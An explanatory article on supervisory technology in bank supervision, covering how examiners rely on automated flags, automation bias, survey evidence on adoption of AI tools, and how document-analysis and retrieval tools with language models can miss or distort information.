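# Supervisory technology in bank supervision and how far examiners depend on its flags

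## What do bank examiners do, and where do automated flags enter their work?

Bank supervision is the work of a public authority that continually checks whether banks are sound and follow the rules, and intervenes when they fall short. In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks directly, and national authorities supervise the smaller ones. In the United States, several authorities share the work, including the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Examiners are the staff who assess the banks.

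Bank examiners have more material than they can read closely. *High expectation but low integration* (Chiu and Prenio, 2026) reports that Hong Kong's supervision platform holds millions of documents. The paper was written for the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), the part of the Bank for International Settlements that studies supervisory practice. To handle this volume, many authorities use software that sorts through returns, loan records and letters and flags some of them as needing attention. Flags save time because examiners can look less closely at whatever isn't flagged, which is also why a wrong or missing flag can do harm.

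### Visits, returns and ratings

Off-site monitoring means assessing a bank from reports and data, without a visit. In an on-site examination, examiners go into the bank, where they can open loan files, test systems and question staff. *Making suptech work* (Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2025) lists regulatory reports, public disclosures and on-site examinations as the traditional sources of information. Authorities now also use market data, news articles and social media.

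The private information examiners gather on a visit loses value over time, and Hirtle and Lopez (1999), cited by Gambacorta and colleagues, argue that the frequency of visits should depend on how fast this happens. In practice, the law sets the schedule, and US banks normally face an examination every 12 months. Since September 2026, well-rated banks with less than $6 billion in assets can qualify for an 18-month cycle, up from a limit of $3 billion, according to the law firm Sheppard's *Federal Reserve Expands 18-Month Examination Cycle Eligibility For Banks Under $6 Billion* (2026). The Federal Reserve can still examine a bank sooner if, for example, its finances deteriorate. Between visits, supervisors rely on off-site monitoring to notice such deterioration.

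American examiners rate banks under a system called CAMELS, which stands for capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They score each component, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (best) to 5. The system dates from 1979, and Mondaq's *FFIEC Proposes Comprehensive Revisions To The CAMELS Rating System* (2026) dates its last revision to 1996. Authorities also use the rating to identify banks that need heightened attention, according to the CSBS press release *Agencies Request Comment on Financial Institutions Rating System* (2026), so the rating from one visit helps determine how soon examiners return.

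In May 2026 the FFIEC, the council through which US authorities set common examination standards, proposed to tie CAMELS ratings more closely to material financial risks and less to policies, procedures and documentation. Examiners are currently instructed to give the management component "special consideration" in the overall rating. ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposed changes to CAMELS rating system* (2026) reports that the proposal would delete that instruction. It would also remove management depth and succession from the factors examiners weigh, according to Mondaq. If the council adopts these changes, the rating will probably depend more on facts that a model can extract from a bank's regulatory return and less on impressions that examiners must visit the bank to form.

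The ECB's counterpart is the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP), in which it scores each bank's business model, governance, and risks to capital and liquidity, then sets requirements for that bank. The scoring rules leave some room for judgement. For each large bank, a joint supervisory team of staff from the ECB and national authorities in several countries does the work. Team members share a platform called IMAS, which holds risk assessments, scores, inspection findings and correspondence with the bank. Chiu and Prenio report that IMAS supports over 70% of the ECB's supervisory processes.

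### One bank through the supervision cycle

Chiu and Prenio describe supervision as a cycle of planning, risk assessment, engagement with the bank, action and reporting, in which the results of one stage can inform the others. The example below follows a hypothetical medium-sized bank that has lent heavily against office buildings. The tools in the example are real, but they belong to different authorities, and no single authority necessarily has them all. Most come from *Peering through the hype*, for which Prenio (2024) interviewed eight authorities about tools that had or had not come into regular use.

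In the planning stage, the authority sets its priorities and divides its staff among banks. One authority in Prenio's interviews uses an internal risk rating system for this, and its examiners helped calibrate the parameters. Another has a platform that scores each institution's exposure to cyber risk, which helps focus on-site work. If the office lender scores as low-risk, it gets fewer examiner-hours, so the tool influences the assessment before examiners review any of its files.

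Most flags arrive during risk assessment, when examiners analyse the bank's risks, check its compliance and compare it with its peers. A machine-learning tool at one authority looks for loans that small banks and non-bank lenders have put in the wrong risk class. It can go through a whole portfolio faster than staff could by hand, or even by random sampling. A different authority runs an early-warning system with four parts:

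- a document analyser that flags submissions for further review
- a model that predicts risks from regulatory reports
- a web search for signs of trouble at an institution
- a map of related entities, for judging how trouble might spread

These parts can produce conflicting results. For example, the predictive model may raise no flag because the office lender's borrowers are all paying on time, while the document analyser flags a board paper about loans that will be hard to refinance next year. The examiner has to decide which result should guide the afternoon's work.

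Examiners then raise their concerns with the bank before they decide what to do. If a concern came from a flag, the bank can respond to it, perhaps with a recent valuation that the tool didn't have. New flags can also enter at this stage. For example, if the bank nominates a new chief risk officer, the authority has to judge whether the candidate is fit for the post. One authority uses a language tool to pre-screen the questionnaires for such appointments and highlight possible issues.

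In the action stage, the bank and the authority may agree on a plan, such as new valuations of every office loan by June, and examiners follow its progress. IMAS records these measures and sends automatic alerts about deadlines and required steps. Whether a flag leads to action also depends on what examiners may pursue. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC finalised rules that direct examiners to focus on material financial risks, as Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*. Under these rules, an examiner who receives a flag about poor paperwork would presumably have to connect it to a financial risk before pressing the bank.

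At the reporting stage, supervisors compile the results for senior officials, other stakeholders and the public. The cyber platform produces dashboards for the whole sector and for single institutions. The results also inform the next plan. If the office loans drew no attention this year, the record will show little cause for concern about the bank, making it easy to postpone the next review.

### What counts as suptech

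These tools are commonly called suptech, short for supervisory technology. The term was new in November 2017, when Ravi Menon, then managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, explained it at a fintech festival. In *Singapore FinTech journey 2.0*, Menon (2017) said the aims were to make supervision more effective and the burden of compliance less painful for firms. One of his examples was a system, then in development, to comb through the 3,000 suspicious transaction reports that financial institutions in Singapore filed each month.

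The usual definition came a year later, in Broeders and Prenio's *Innovative technology in financial supervision (suptech)* (2018), which describes suptech as "the use of innovative technology by supervisory agencies to support supervision". Gambacorta and colleagues read "innovative" as excluding systems that authorities have long used, and *The suptech generations* (2019) reserves the term "suptech" for tools that apply big data or artificial intelligence.

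Statistical screening of banks is decades older than the term "suptech". US authorities were using computers to screen banks' returns in the 1970s, and in 2018 Broeders and Prenio listed early-warning systems among the tools "now entrenched" at a number of authorities. Examiners face the same question of how far to trust a list of flagged banks, whether an old regression or a new machine-learning model produced it.

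### Ranking, drafting and acting

The tool's function matters more. Many tools rank work, including the loan-classification tool and a network tool, described by Prenio, that finds clusters of suspicious behaviour in transaction reports so that an authority can target its anti-money-laundering work. The examiner still reads the loan file or report and makes the finding, but the tool sets, or at least suggests, the reading order, and the examiner may never get to items near the bottom of the list.

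Other tools draft or summarise. One authority built software to write examiners' working papers and letters to institutions, but staff were slow to adopt it, which the authority attributed to a lack of confidence in the tool. Newer projects aim to help examiners review documents as well. Chiu and Prenio report that Brazil's central bank is testing generative AI, which produces text from instructions, with the aim of automating routine work such as going through questionnaire responses. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority is developing similar functions to help examiners reconcile documents for its own version of the CAMELS rating. An omission from a summary is harder to notice than a low ranking in a list, because examiners can scroll down to low-ranked items but must go back to the original to find a missing fact.

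A tool can also carry out a step in the process itself. In 2018 Broeders and Prenio wrote that suptech applications served as input to human judgement and did not replace it. Chiu and Prenio's 2026 paper describes an unnamed authority that has deployed an AI agent for regulatory applications. The agent checks whether a submission has the required content and pulls data about the applicant to test other requirements. It then sends the submission back for revision, forwards it to an examiner or approves it. Chiu and Prenio do not say how often it approves an application, or whether a person reviews the approvals. Without that review, an examiner would have no chance to disagree with an approval.

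### Automation bias

Automation bias means giving an automated output more weight than its accuracy warrants. Psychologists developed the idea in research on pilots and cockpit automation, and they distinguish errors of omission from errors of commission. The two cases that follow are hypothetical examples of these errors at the office lender.

An omission error is a failure to notice a problem because the tool did not flag it. Suppose a bank has extended the same large loan three times so that the borrower never falls behind. The returns show no arrears and the model raises no flag. The extensions are recorded in the loan file, but an examiner who would once have routinely pulled a few large files sees no flag and doesn't open it. Prenio gives a similar warning that a specialised AI tool can identify only the risk it learned from past data, and that users may expect more of it.

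By contrast, an examiner makes a commission error by acting on a wrong flag despite evidence against it. For example, the classification tool flags a hotel loan as classed too favourably. The loan file contains a new valuation and a government guarantee, but the tool reads neither. The examiner has seen both and still tells the bank to reclassify the loan.

An examiner who sensibly relies on a tool that is right nine times out of ten will still sometimes follow a wrong flag, so following one is not enough to show automation bias. To show bias, a researcher would need to know how accurate the tool is and what the examiner would have concluded without it. The FSI's surveys and interviews were not designed to measure either. They record what the tools do and whether staff use them, so they show where automation bias could arise in bank supervision but not how often it does.

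### Who else could catch the mistake

An examiner's own view carries unusual weight because few people can correct it. CAMELS ratings are confidential, and banks generally cannot challenge them in public (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CAMELS reform arrives*, 2026). Depositors and investors see the published accounts and perhaps a share price, but not the loan files, the rating or the flags. Academics can see little more, and Gambacorta and colleagues give confidentiality as one reason that research on bank supervision is quite limited.

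The bank itself sees a good deal, and it has every reason to contest a false alarm, which it can do at the engagement stage. But it has little reason to point out a weakness that the tool and the examiner have both missed. Banks would therefore probably challenge commission errors but not omission errors, although this is inferred from their incentives and has not been measured.

The remaining check on an examiner's work is colleagues inside the authority. Where systems are fragmented, according to Chiu and Prenio, on-site examiners keep working files on their own devices and hand over only the final report. An integrated platform lets managers see the supporting documents and the examiner's reasoning while the work is under way. This should help managers catch what the examiner missed, but less so if they start from the same dashboard, with the same flag missing.

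## How widely do authorities use these tools, and for what?

Most of the evidence on the spread of suptech comes from questionnaires that authorities fill in about themselves. The FSI has the longest series. In 2018 it set up the Informal Suptech Network, a forum where authorities compare their tools, and it sends its questionnaires to the members. Nearly all respondents use at least one tool. By 2024, about half had a tool that was essential to a supervisory process. In early 2025, generative AI was still optional almost everywhere examiners used it.

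### From experiments to working tools

The FSI's first papers on suptech dealt mostly with experiments. In 2018 Broeders and Prenio set out what a suptech strategy should contain, including achievable targets and a step-by-step plan to reach full use. *The suptech generations* reported in 2019 that about half of the authorities in an FSI survey had no strategy. In a 2021 FSI paper, Beerman and colleagues urged authorities to build their tools into everyday supervisory processes. Prenio later pointed out that none of these papers really examined whether authorities had done so.

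The FSI and the BIS Innovation Hub, which develops technology for central banks, surveyed 50 authorities in 2023. Of these, 47 had suptech projects and 44 had put at least one tool into use. The most common uses were displaying data, handling regulatory reports, assessing financial risk and automating parts of the supervisory process. The figure of 44 does not measure how extensively each authority uses suptech, because an authority with a single dashboard counts the same as the ECB with IMAS.

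### Successful tools and critical tools

In February and March 2024, Prenio asked the network which tools had worked. Of the 32 authorities that responded, 23 (72%) had at least one tool they considered successfully deployed, and 17 (53%) had at least one critical tool.

The paper gives the share of authorities that assess their tools' success as "more than a third" in the text but 72% in the graph. The graph is probably right, since Prenio also calls these authorities a majority. All the authorities that assess success reported a successful tool, so the nine that reported none must be the nine that make no assessment. Some of those nine may have tools that work well but that nobody has evaluated.

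Almost all authorities that assess the success of their tools measure how much staff use them. About half consider whether the intended users know about the tools, and more than a third consider the time saved. Only a small minority count the supervisory issues the tools have found. Prenio concludes that most deployed tools are meant to make supervision more efficient rather than more effective.

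Later accounts of success also emphasize time saved and how much the tools are used. *Closing the gap*, an S&P Global article by Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, describes a central bank whose AI agent for risk analysis cut review time from one week to less than a day. The article adds that the agent can identify issues that manual checks might miss, but it doesn't report how many it found or how many errors it made. Chiu and Prenio cite more than 50,000 messages exchanged through the ECB's platform as a sign that banks use it.

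Usage, time saved and the number of issues found do not show how many problems a tool misses. Suppose a loan-classification tool checks 1,000 loans, of which 50 are in the wrong risk class. It flags 40 loans, and 30 of those are in the wrong class. Examiners use the tool every time and read 40 files where they might have read hundreds. The authority would record high usage, a large time saving and 30 issues found. To find the other 20 misclassified loans, someone would have to review loans that the tool did not flag.

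The respondents agreed much more closely on what makes a tool critical. Almost all of them said a tool is critical if examiners cannot carry out a supervisory process, or part of one, without it. This definition does not cover how far examiners believe the tool. For example, an authority's system might not open the file on a proposed bank director until a language tool has screened the questionnaire. That tool is critical even if the examiner then reads every answer herself. An optional dashboard would not count as critical, though an examiner might never look beyond its risk scores.

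Tools for assessing financial risk produce many of the flags on banks and loans. Fewer than half of the 23 authorities with successful tools (at most 11) had a successful risk-assessment tool, while almost two thirds of the 17 with critical tools (about 11) had a critical one. So nearly every authority that got a risk-assessment tool to work also seems to have come to need it. Prenio concludes more cautiously that these tools may be hard to build but could have a significant impact.

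Prenio's interviews suggest why some tools become critical and others don't. One authority had long collected detailed data on individual loans, and a new tool made it easier for its examiners to compare banks' recent mortgages by interest rate, purpose and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. Another authority pooled all its supervisory data and found more interest among staff than it had expected, but few of them knew the programming language needed to get at the data. Several authorities had built tools to monitor what people say about banks on social media. These were easy to build, but some platforms stopped allowing automated collection of posts, and supervisors had not traditionally used such posts. Some tools also stay out of regular use because examiners distrust them.

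### Generative AI, mostly at the examiner's discretion

Prenio (2025), in *Starting with the basics*, surveyed the network about generative AI between January and March 2025. Of the 42 authorities that responded, 32 were experimenting with it, developing applications or using them for supervision. Only 12 were already using them. Adoption differed little between authorities in advanced and emerging economies. Authorities most often cited outdated computer systems, data security and a lack of technical skills as obstacles, and some were still unsure what they would use the technology for.

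The applications in use mostly helped with basic document work, such as editing inspection reports or summarising news articles and banks' submissions. Staff widely used publicly available products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot for these tasks. Applications that assess a bank's documents against the rules were more often still in development or experimental.

Only one authority had a supervisory process that required the use of a generative AI application. At most of the others, examiners could choose whether to use the applications. A year earlier, 17 of 32 authorities had suptech of some kind that counted as critical, under a test similar to this requirement. Most of the software that supervision could not do without was therefore probably older than generative AI.

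Examiners can rely heavily on a tool even when using it is optional. An examiner who has a long submission summarised, for example, may treat the summary as complete and never open the original. Respondents most often named inaccurate information and user acceptance as the challenges in building generative AI into their processes. Yet some also expected it to give them more accurate information, which Prenio calls surprising. He suggests that authorities may worry less about errors when an application serves only as a reference. That would be reasonable if examiners check what they look up, but the survey did not measure whether they do.

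### Integrated systems and the use of AI

Chiu and Prenio surveyed the network again between February and April 2026, this time asking about the systems that hold supervisory data and manage examiners' work. Only eight of the 43 respondents were fully integrated, meaning that their systems for collecting data, assessing risk, monitoring compliance and managing workflow were all connected. Another 15 had connected systems for at least two of these functions, and 20 had no integration. About two thirds of the authorities without integration said that their separate tools already met their needs, and none cited a lack of budget.

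AI was more common among authorities whose systems were fully or partly integrated. Of those 23 authorities, more than half used traditional AI, such as machine learning, and almost half used generative AI. Of the 20 without integration, eight (40%) used traditional AI and four (20%) used generative AI.

Chiu and Prenio argue that integration makes AI easier to adopt because it gives the software standardised data in one place, and because an AI agent cannot carry out a task across systems that aren't connected. This is plausible, but the difference between the groups could have other causes. About two thirds of the authorities with integrated systems also had strategies for digital transformation, data governance and suptech, compared with 40% of the rest, so those with integrated systems may be better organised or more interested in technology. The groups are small enough that the gap in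 traditional AI would close if a few authorities had answered differently.

These shares imply that roughly 15 of the 43 authorities were using generative AI in early 2026, compared with 12 of 42 a year earlier. The respondents changed between the surveys, so use may have grown modestly or not at all.

Integrating these tools into a single system may affect how much examiners rely on them, as well as whether they adopt them. In February 2026 the ECB launched a first version of its SSM Cockpit, which is meant to give supervisors a single entry point to AI assistants, dashboards and IMAS. Examiners who once had to ask a specialist unit for an analysis could then find it alongside the bank's file. That would make the analysis easier to use and probably harder to ignore, although the survey contains no evidence of this.

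Many of the authorities in these surveys do more than supervise banks. Of the 43 respondents in 2026, 86% supervised banks, 44% insurers and 33% securities markets, and about half worked on anti-money-laundering. When such an authority reports a useful tool, the people using it may not be bank examiners. For example, Prenio found that different groups of staff used the four-part early-warning system described in the previous section to different degrees. The group that had made it part of their daily work supervised investment funds.

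### Surveys beyond the FSI's network

Prenio's 2024 survey covered members of the Informal Suptech Network, which he acknowledges are the authorities most active in suptech. He found that 66% of respondents had a suptech strategy or roadmap. The figure was 26% in a broader sample of 112 authorities that Gambacorta and colleagues studied with data from the same year. Differences in wording may explain part of the gap.

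Gambacorta and colleagues' data came from the Cambridge SupTech Lab, a university group that studies and supports suptech, and from the company Digital Transformation Solutions. The survey listed 104 possible uses of suptech, and each authority marked how far it had got with each one. On average, authorities had deployed tools for about seven uses, but many had deployed none and one had deployed 45. Deployment was most advanced in prudential supervision and financial stability monitoring. It was much rarer for newer risks such as cyber threats and digital assets, and tools for consumer protection were mostly still tests or prototypes.

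In the same survey, 76 authorities answered an optional section on AI. Only five of them (6.6%) had fully deployed AI-based tools, while another 34% were exploring or piloting them. Gambacorta and colleagues also found that authorities with all three strategies (digital transformation, data governance and suptech) used about 20 more applications on average than those without. A good strategy may well help authorities adopt more tools, but authorities that already have dozens of tools also have more reason to write a strategy.

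The *State of SupTech Report 2025* found that 197 authorities in 140 countries had deployed at least one tool, up from 54 authorities in 2022, according to Wellington and Resch's *How financial regulators are using technology to protect consumers* (2025). But the survey also grew. Cambridge SupTech Lab's *State of SupTech Report 2023* drew on 64 authorities. The following year's edition drew on 139, and 228 had answered over three years, according to the lab's newsletter, *The SupTech Pulse*. Fernández and colleagues put the 2025 sample at 148, so the count of 197 must include authorities that did not answer that year. Some of the increase therefore comes from finding more authorities with tools, and the figures don't show how much.

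In Fernández and colleagues' 2025 results for generative AI, 36% of the authorities surveyed said it did not yet apply to their work, and 30% were in an initial exploration phase. Another 16% were running pilots, and 16% had limited deployments. Only 2%, or about three authorities, described sustained deployment with continuous improvement. According to the World Economic Forum's *How better data practices are shaping the next phase of financial supervision* (2026), 38% of authorities named weak data governance as a material barrier.

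Two publications disagree about what a pair of figures from the 2025 report measures. CGAP's *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion*, a brief from a think tank housed at the World Bank, puts the use of "AI-powered SupTech" at 85% in advanced economies and 53% in emerging ones. Starling Insights' *Closing the Gap in AI-Powered SupTech* (2026) gives the same percentages for suptech of any kind. Starling's reading is much more likely to be right, because other figures for AI use in these economies add up to well under 53%. *Closing the Gap* also reports that 30% of authorities in emerging economies were piloting AI-powered tools or deploying them on a limited basis, and Fernández and colleagues put widespread use of AI in developing economies at 1.8%.

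### Why estimates of AI use differ

The steepest rise in AI use appears in the annual benchmarks of Central Banking, a trade publication. For 2025, *Supervisors widely use suptech tools for data collection and validation* reports that 21 of 33 institutions used suptech. Of those 21, 20 used it to collect and validate data, and 17 used it for analysis. Only 24.2% of the 33 institutions used AI. A year later, *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* found that 25.7% of 35 institutions reported no AI use. That leaves 26 institutions, or 74.3%, though the article says "more than 75%". They most commonly used AI for summarising.

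A rise from about a quarter to three quarters in one year is large even for samples of this size. Some of it is probably real, since summarising software has become cheap and easy to obtain, but some may be due to differences in who responded. The table compares the benchmarks with the other surveys. Shares are rounded or calculated from the published counts.

| Source | Period | Authorities | What counts as use | Share |
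|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambacorta and colleagues | 2024 | 76 | Fully deployed AI-based tools | 7% |
| Prenio | Early 2025 | 42 | Generative AI in use | 29% |
| Central Banking | 2025 | 33 | Any use of AI | 24% |
| Fernández and colleagues | 2025 | 148 | Generative AI in limited or sustained deployment | 18% |
| Chiu and Prenio | Early 2026 | 43 | Generative AI in use | About 35% |
| Central Banking | 2026 | 35 | Any use of AI | 74% |

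The two figures for 2026 conflict less than they appear to. In Chiu and Prenio's survey, close to half of the authorities used traditional AI and about a third used generative AI. If these two groups overlapped little, around three quarters of authorities could be using at least one kind. Central Banking's measure also includes any institution that uses AI at all, so one where a single team summarises reports with a chatbot could be counted the same way as one where AI screens every regulatory return.

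Adoption estimates also depend on whether they count pilots, especially for AI agents. Fernández and colleagues found only a handful of authorities prototyping and testing agents, all for low-risk tasks. They contrast this with a figure of around 28% from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which includes authorities still piloting agents. That report's sample included 130 central banks and other financial regulators, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services*.

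Counting tools instead of authorities makes AI look more established. Fernández and colleagues examined Digital Transformation Solutions' catalogue of 390 suptech tools. AI featured in 304 of them, and 61% of those were in use, compared with 76% of the tools without AI. A few very active authorities can account for many entries in such a catalogue, and authorities with no tools don't appear in it at all. A European Banking Authority survey of anti-money-laundering supervisors in the EU also counted tools and found that nearly half were already in production, according to another issue of Cambridge SupTech Lab's *The SupTech Pulse*.

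In most of these surveys, each authority gives a single response. Gambacorta and colleagues note that senior staff typically complete the Cambridge questionnaire. A senior manager will know whether the authority has bought a summarising tool and may know how often staff open it, but is less likely to know whether an examiner who reads the summary also reads the bank's own document.

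## How do the document-analysis tools read a bank's papers?

A bank sends its supervisor policies, board minutes, loan files and answers to questionnaires, and much of this is prose. Document-analysis tools help examiners find the parts that matter. A typical tool converts each page to text, translates it if necessary, cuts it into short passages, and sorts or searches them. Newer tools add a language model, which uses the passages found to write a summary or answer a question.

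Information can drop out at every stage, and later stages usually can't restore it. For example, the board of the office lender from the first section has discussed a paper about loans that will be hard to refinance next year. Suppose the bank is German and its supervisor receives the paper as a 60-page scan.

### From the page to the passage

Optical character recognition turns the image of a page into letters and numbers. Files that already contain digital text can skip this stage. One authority in Prenio's 2025 survey receives long annual compliance reports on payment firms as scanned PDFs, slides and tables. It built a tool that extracts the text from all these formats, including from images.

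Recognition software handles clean print well but has more trouble with faint copies, handwriting and tables. In the office lender's paper, it might shift a column so that one loan's maturity date lands beside another borrower's name. It might also skip a handwritten "not agreed" in the margin. Some files contain other files, such as the spreadsheet behind a chart, and the tool misses the contents of any embedded file it doesn't open.

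Translation matters most at the ECB, where a supervisory team may include people who can't read the bank's language. The ECB's text platform, Athena, gives staff on inspections English versions of credit files written in local languages, according to Central Banking's *Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, a 2023 award profile. Even a fluent translation can lose a distinction that examiners need. The German word *Stundung* might come out as "deferral" when the supervisory term is "forbearance", meaning a concession to a borrower in difficulty. An examiner who searches the English text for "forbearance" could miss the passage. A colleague who reads German could catch the error only by opening the original.

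The software next cuts the text into passages, often a paragraph or a few hundred words long, because a whole document covers too many subjects to match one question well. A cut can separate a statement from its context. Suppose one passage in the board paper lists eight office loans that mature next year, and the next begins, "Management does not expect to renew these on current terms." The second passage contains the bad news but doesn't mention offices or loans. Developers can let passages overlap or attach the section heading to each one, but neither measure helps much if an important qualification is in an appendix 40 pages later.

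### Finding the relevant passages

Some tools sort passages by topic, using a model that learns from examples people have labelled. Athena's developers gathered labelled examples on a broad range of risk topics, according to Central Banking's profile. Athena's models identify the type of document, place text in a hierarchy of topics, rate its tone and pick out the names of supervised banks.

One tool covered in Prenio's 2024 interviews marks risks in banks' documents one topic at a time. The authority had used it for climate risk, cloud computing, cyber risk and the effects of COVID-19, among others, and had to adjust the design for each new topic. This approach suits questions that examiners ask every year, but it works poorly for a risk that nobody has labelled yet.

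Tone ratings and name searches can also mislead. Board minutes tend to be neutral, so "the board noted the update on refinancing" may be the only trace of an alarming discussion. If a subsidiary's name doesn't resemble its parent's, the tool may fail to connect the two, and a search for the parent will then miss the subsidiary's documents.

Other tools search the text for whatever the examiner asks. A keyword search looks for the same words, while a search by meaning can also find the same idea in different words. To do this, a model converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers called embeddings. Developers train the model so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The tool can then treat each list as an arrow in space and measure how closely two arrows align, often with this formula:

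similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the embedding of the question and p is the embedding of a passage. The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two to show the arithmetic. If q is (3, 4) and p is (4, 3), the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, so the passage is a close match. If p is (4, −3), the similarity is 0 and the passage has little to do with the question.

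With this method, a search for "loans that may not be refinanced" can find "the borrowers have yet to secure new funding", although the two phrases share almost no words. However, a passage can be on the same subject as the question without answering it. "We have no concerns about refinancing" and "we have serious concerns about refinancing" may get nearly the same score. Keyword search often works better for exact items such as a loan number, so developers sometimes combine the two methods.

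The tool then ranks the passages by score and returns those above a cut-off, such as the top 20. An examiner working from a list can ask for more results. But if the tool passes only the top ten passages to a language model, the model can't use any ranked lower.

### Precision and recall

Two measures describe how well a search worked. Precision is the share of the returned passages that are relevant. Recall is the share of all relevant passages that the tool returned.

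Suppose the office lender's documents contain 10,000 passages, of which 50 are relevant to the refinancing problem. The tool returns 60 passages, and 40 of them are relevant.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Not returned | 10 | 9,930 | 9,940 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Precision is 40/60, or 67%, and recall is 40/50, or 80%. The examiner finds the 20 false alarms as she reads the results, but the list doesn't show her the 10 relevant passages the tool missed, or how many it missed. She can therefore get a fair idea of the tool's precision from ordinary use, but almost none of its recall.

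This could lead examiners to prefer the wrong tool. Suppose a bank's papers contain 50 relevant passages. One tool returns 20 passages, all of them relevant, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 40%. Another returns 200 passages, of which 48 are relevant, so its precision is 24% and its recall is 96%. The second tool is less pleasant to use because the examiner has to read 152 irrelevant passages, but it finds more than twice as many relevant ones. That matters more if one overlooked paragraph could change the assessment of the bank.

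Overall accuracy, the share of all passages that a tool classifies correctly, is a poor measure when relevant passages are rare. The tool in the table classifies 9,970 of the 10,000 passages correctly, an accuracy of 99.7%, but a tool that returned nothing would still score 99.5%.

As with the misclassified loans in the previous section, measuring recall means checking what the tool left out, and a small random check is unlikely to be enough. An examiner who read a random 300 of the 9,940 passages left out in the example would have about a 74% chance of finding none of the ten relevant ones. A more practical test is to have examiners read a few complete documents, mark every relevant passage and see how many the tool finds. This takes a lot of their time, and they may disagree about what is relevant.

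The test documents also need to resemble the real ones. A tool may have high recall on clean English text but do much worse on scanned German minutes, because some passages are already garbled when the search begins. Small losses also add up across stages. If each of five stages kept 95% of the relevant passages, and the losses were independent, only 77% would remain.

### Summaries written by language models

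Newer tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model receives the examiner's question along with the search results and writes an answer based on those results. In its annual report on supervisory activities, the ECB (2026) says it upgraded Athena with large language models in 2025 to analyse and summarise text for examiners. It has also released AI assistants for querying data and reviewing documents.

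A language model can introduce errors even when the search has found the right passages. It may state something that none of the passages support, usually called a hallucination. It may also drop a qualification, for example by shortening "two of the eight borrowers have signed new loan agreements" to "borrowers have signed new loan agreements", which would make the office lender look safer than it is.

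A summary can also leave out material that the search found. In the example above, the search found 40 of the 50 relevant passages. If the summary leaves out the substance of four of those, it covers 36 of the 50, or 72%. An examiner who checks every sentence of the summary against its source may find no mistakes even though 14 relevant passages are missing.

Many developers use citations to make the answers easier to check. Germany's central bank, the Deutsche Bundesbank, has a tool called RegBot or SupBot that answers examiners' questions and gives the source context, according to GFTN's *GenAI in Action*, an account of a session at the Singapore FinTech Festival. Prenio describes a chatbot for regulations that cites the documents behind each answer. An examiner can use a citation to check a claim, but can't tell from it why the tool used that passage rather than others or what it left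 out, so Prenio's statement that the citations eliminate the "black-box" problem seems too strong.

Another authority in Prenio's survey is trying to prevent errors earlier in the process. Its chatbot draws on a fixed collection of the authority's own requirements. The developers have added dictionaries of acronyms, which could help a search for "commercial real estate" find documents that use only "CRE". They have also improved the ranking of search results and added controls to keep answers in line with the approved sources.

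A fixed template can make some omissions visible. One authority is developing a tool to assess recovery plans, in which large banks set out how they would restore their finances under severe stress. The tool checks whether each required element is present, classifies it, gives a reason and marks points that need further review. An examiner then makes the final evaluation. If the tool finds no plan for raising capital, the examiner sees a gap under that heading, whereas a free-form summary might not mention capital at all. The template helps less when the bank's section on raising capital is too vague to be useful.

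The tool for payment firms' compliance reports extracts the text, summarises each report by topic and categorises the firm by how well it complies with the rules. The results go to a dashboard that helps staff choose firms for examination or enforcement, so an error in reading a scanned table could affect which firms they examine.

Prenio's 2025 survey recorded inaccuracy as a concern but gave no error rates. Pedro Machado, who represents the ECB on its Supervisory Board, listed five risks of AI in an October 2025 speech, according to *ECB* (2025), a summary by the consultancy iason. They included inaccuracy and hallucinations, as well as the risk that staff might lose skills. These risks are connected, because examiners who rarely read full documents may become worse at noticing when a summary is wrong.

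### How the ECB's tools fit together

The ECB built its tools for the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM), its joint system with the national authorities. One of them, Athena, holds news articles, banks' documents and examiners' own assessments. In 2023 Central Banking reported that Athena would let more than 1,000 supervisors analyse over 5 million documents. An examiner can use it to follow one bank over several years, or to compare findings across banks and look for outliers.

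Athena has since moved from search towards assistance. The ECB newsletter article *Suptech* (2023) described it as a search engine with text recognition and translation, and listed summaries and question-answering as future plans. The programme of the ECB's *Supervision Innovators Conference 2026* (2026) advertised Athena as an "AI companion for supervisory work", with a separate session on agents for "every supervisory task". That phrase is a slogan, so it is weak evidence of what the agents can do.

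ECB staff told Central Banking that they were committed to keeping a "human in the loop". An examiner can open the text behind a label, read the context and send feedback that developers use to improve the models. This should help correct wrong labels, because examiners see them. It will probably help less with relevant passages that the tool never returned, because examiners don't see them and can't report the mistake. The feedback may therefore raise precision more than recall.

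Heimdall does a narrower job. Since June 2022 it has read the fitness questionnaires that banks submit for prospective board members and key staff. At the launch, ECB supervisor Elizabeth McCaul explained that it read text according to pre-defined rules (Malay Mail, 2022). It can also translate and analyse the answers. Questionnaires are much easier to process than board papers because the same question appears in the same place each time.

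McCaul said that Heimdall would reduce the potential for human error and free up time for judgement. The ECB's newsletter adds that examiners can concentrate on complex cases. That works only if complex cases look complex on paper. Suppose a candidate falsely answers "no" when asked about past disputes with regulators, so the case looks simple. Reading the form more accurately won't reveal the problem, and an examiner who spends less time on cases that look simple is less likely to look beyond the form.

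ECB slides from 2023 describe Agora as a single store for all prudential data, open to all users in the SSM. According to iason's summary, examiners can query it in ordinary language. This could solve the problem described in the previous section, where few examiners at one authority could use its pooled data because they didn't know the query language.

The software can misinterpret questions asked in ordinary language. If an examiner asks for the office lender's bad loans, it has to choose a date, a definition of "bad" and whether to include subsidiaries. A wrong choice still produces an exact-looking figure, and an examiner who can't read the underlying query may have trouble telling that the figure answers a different question.

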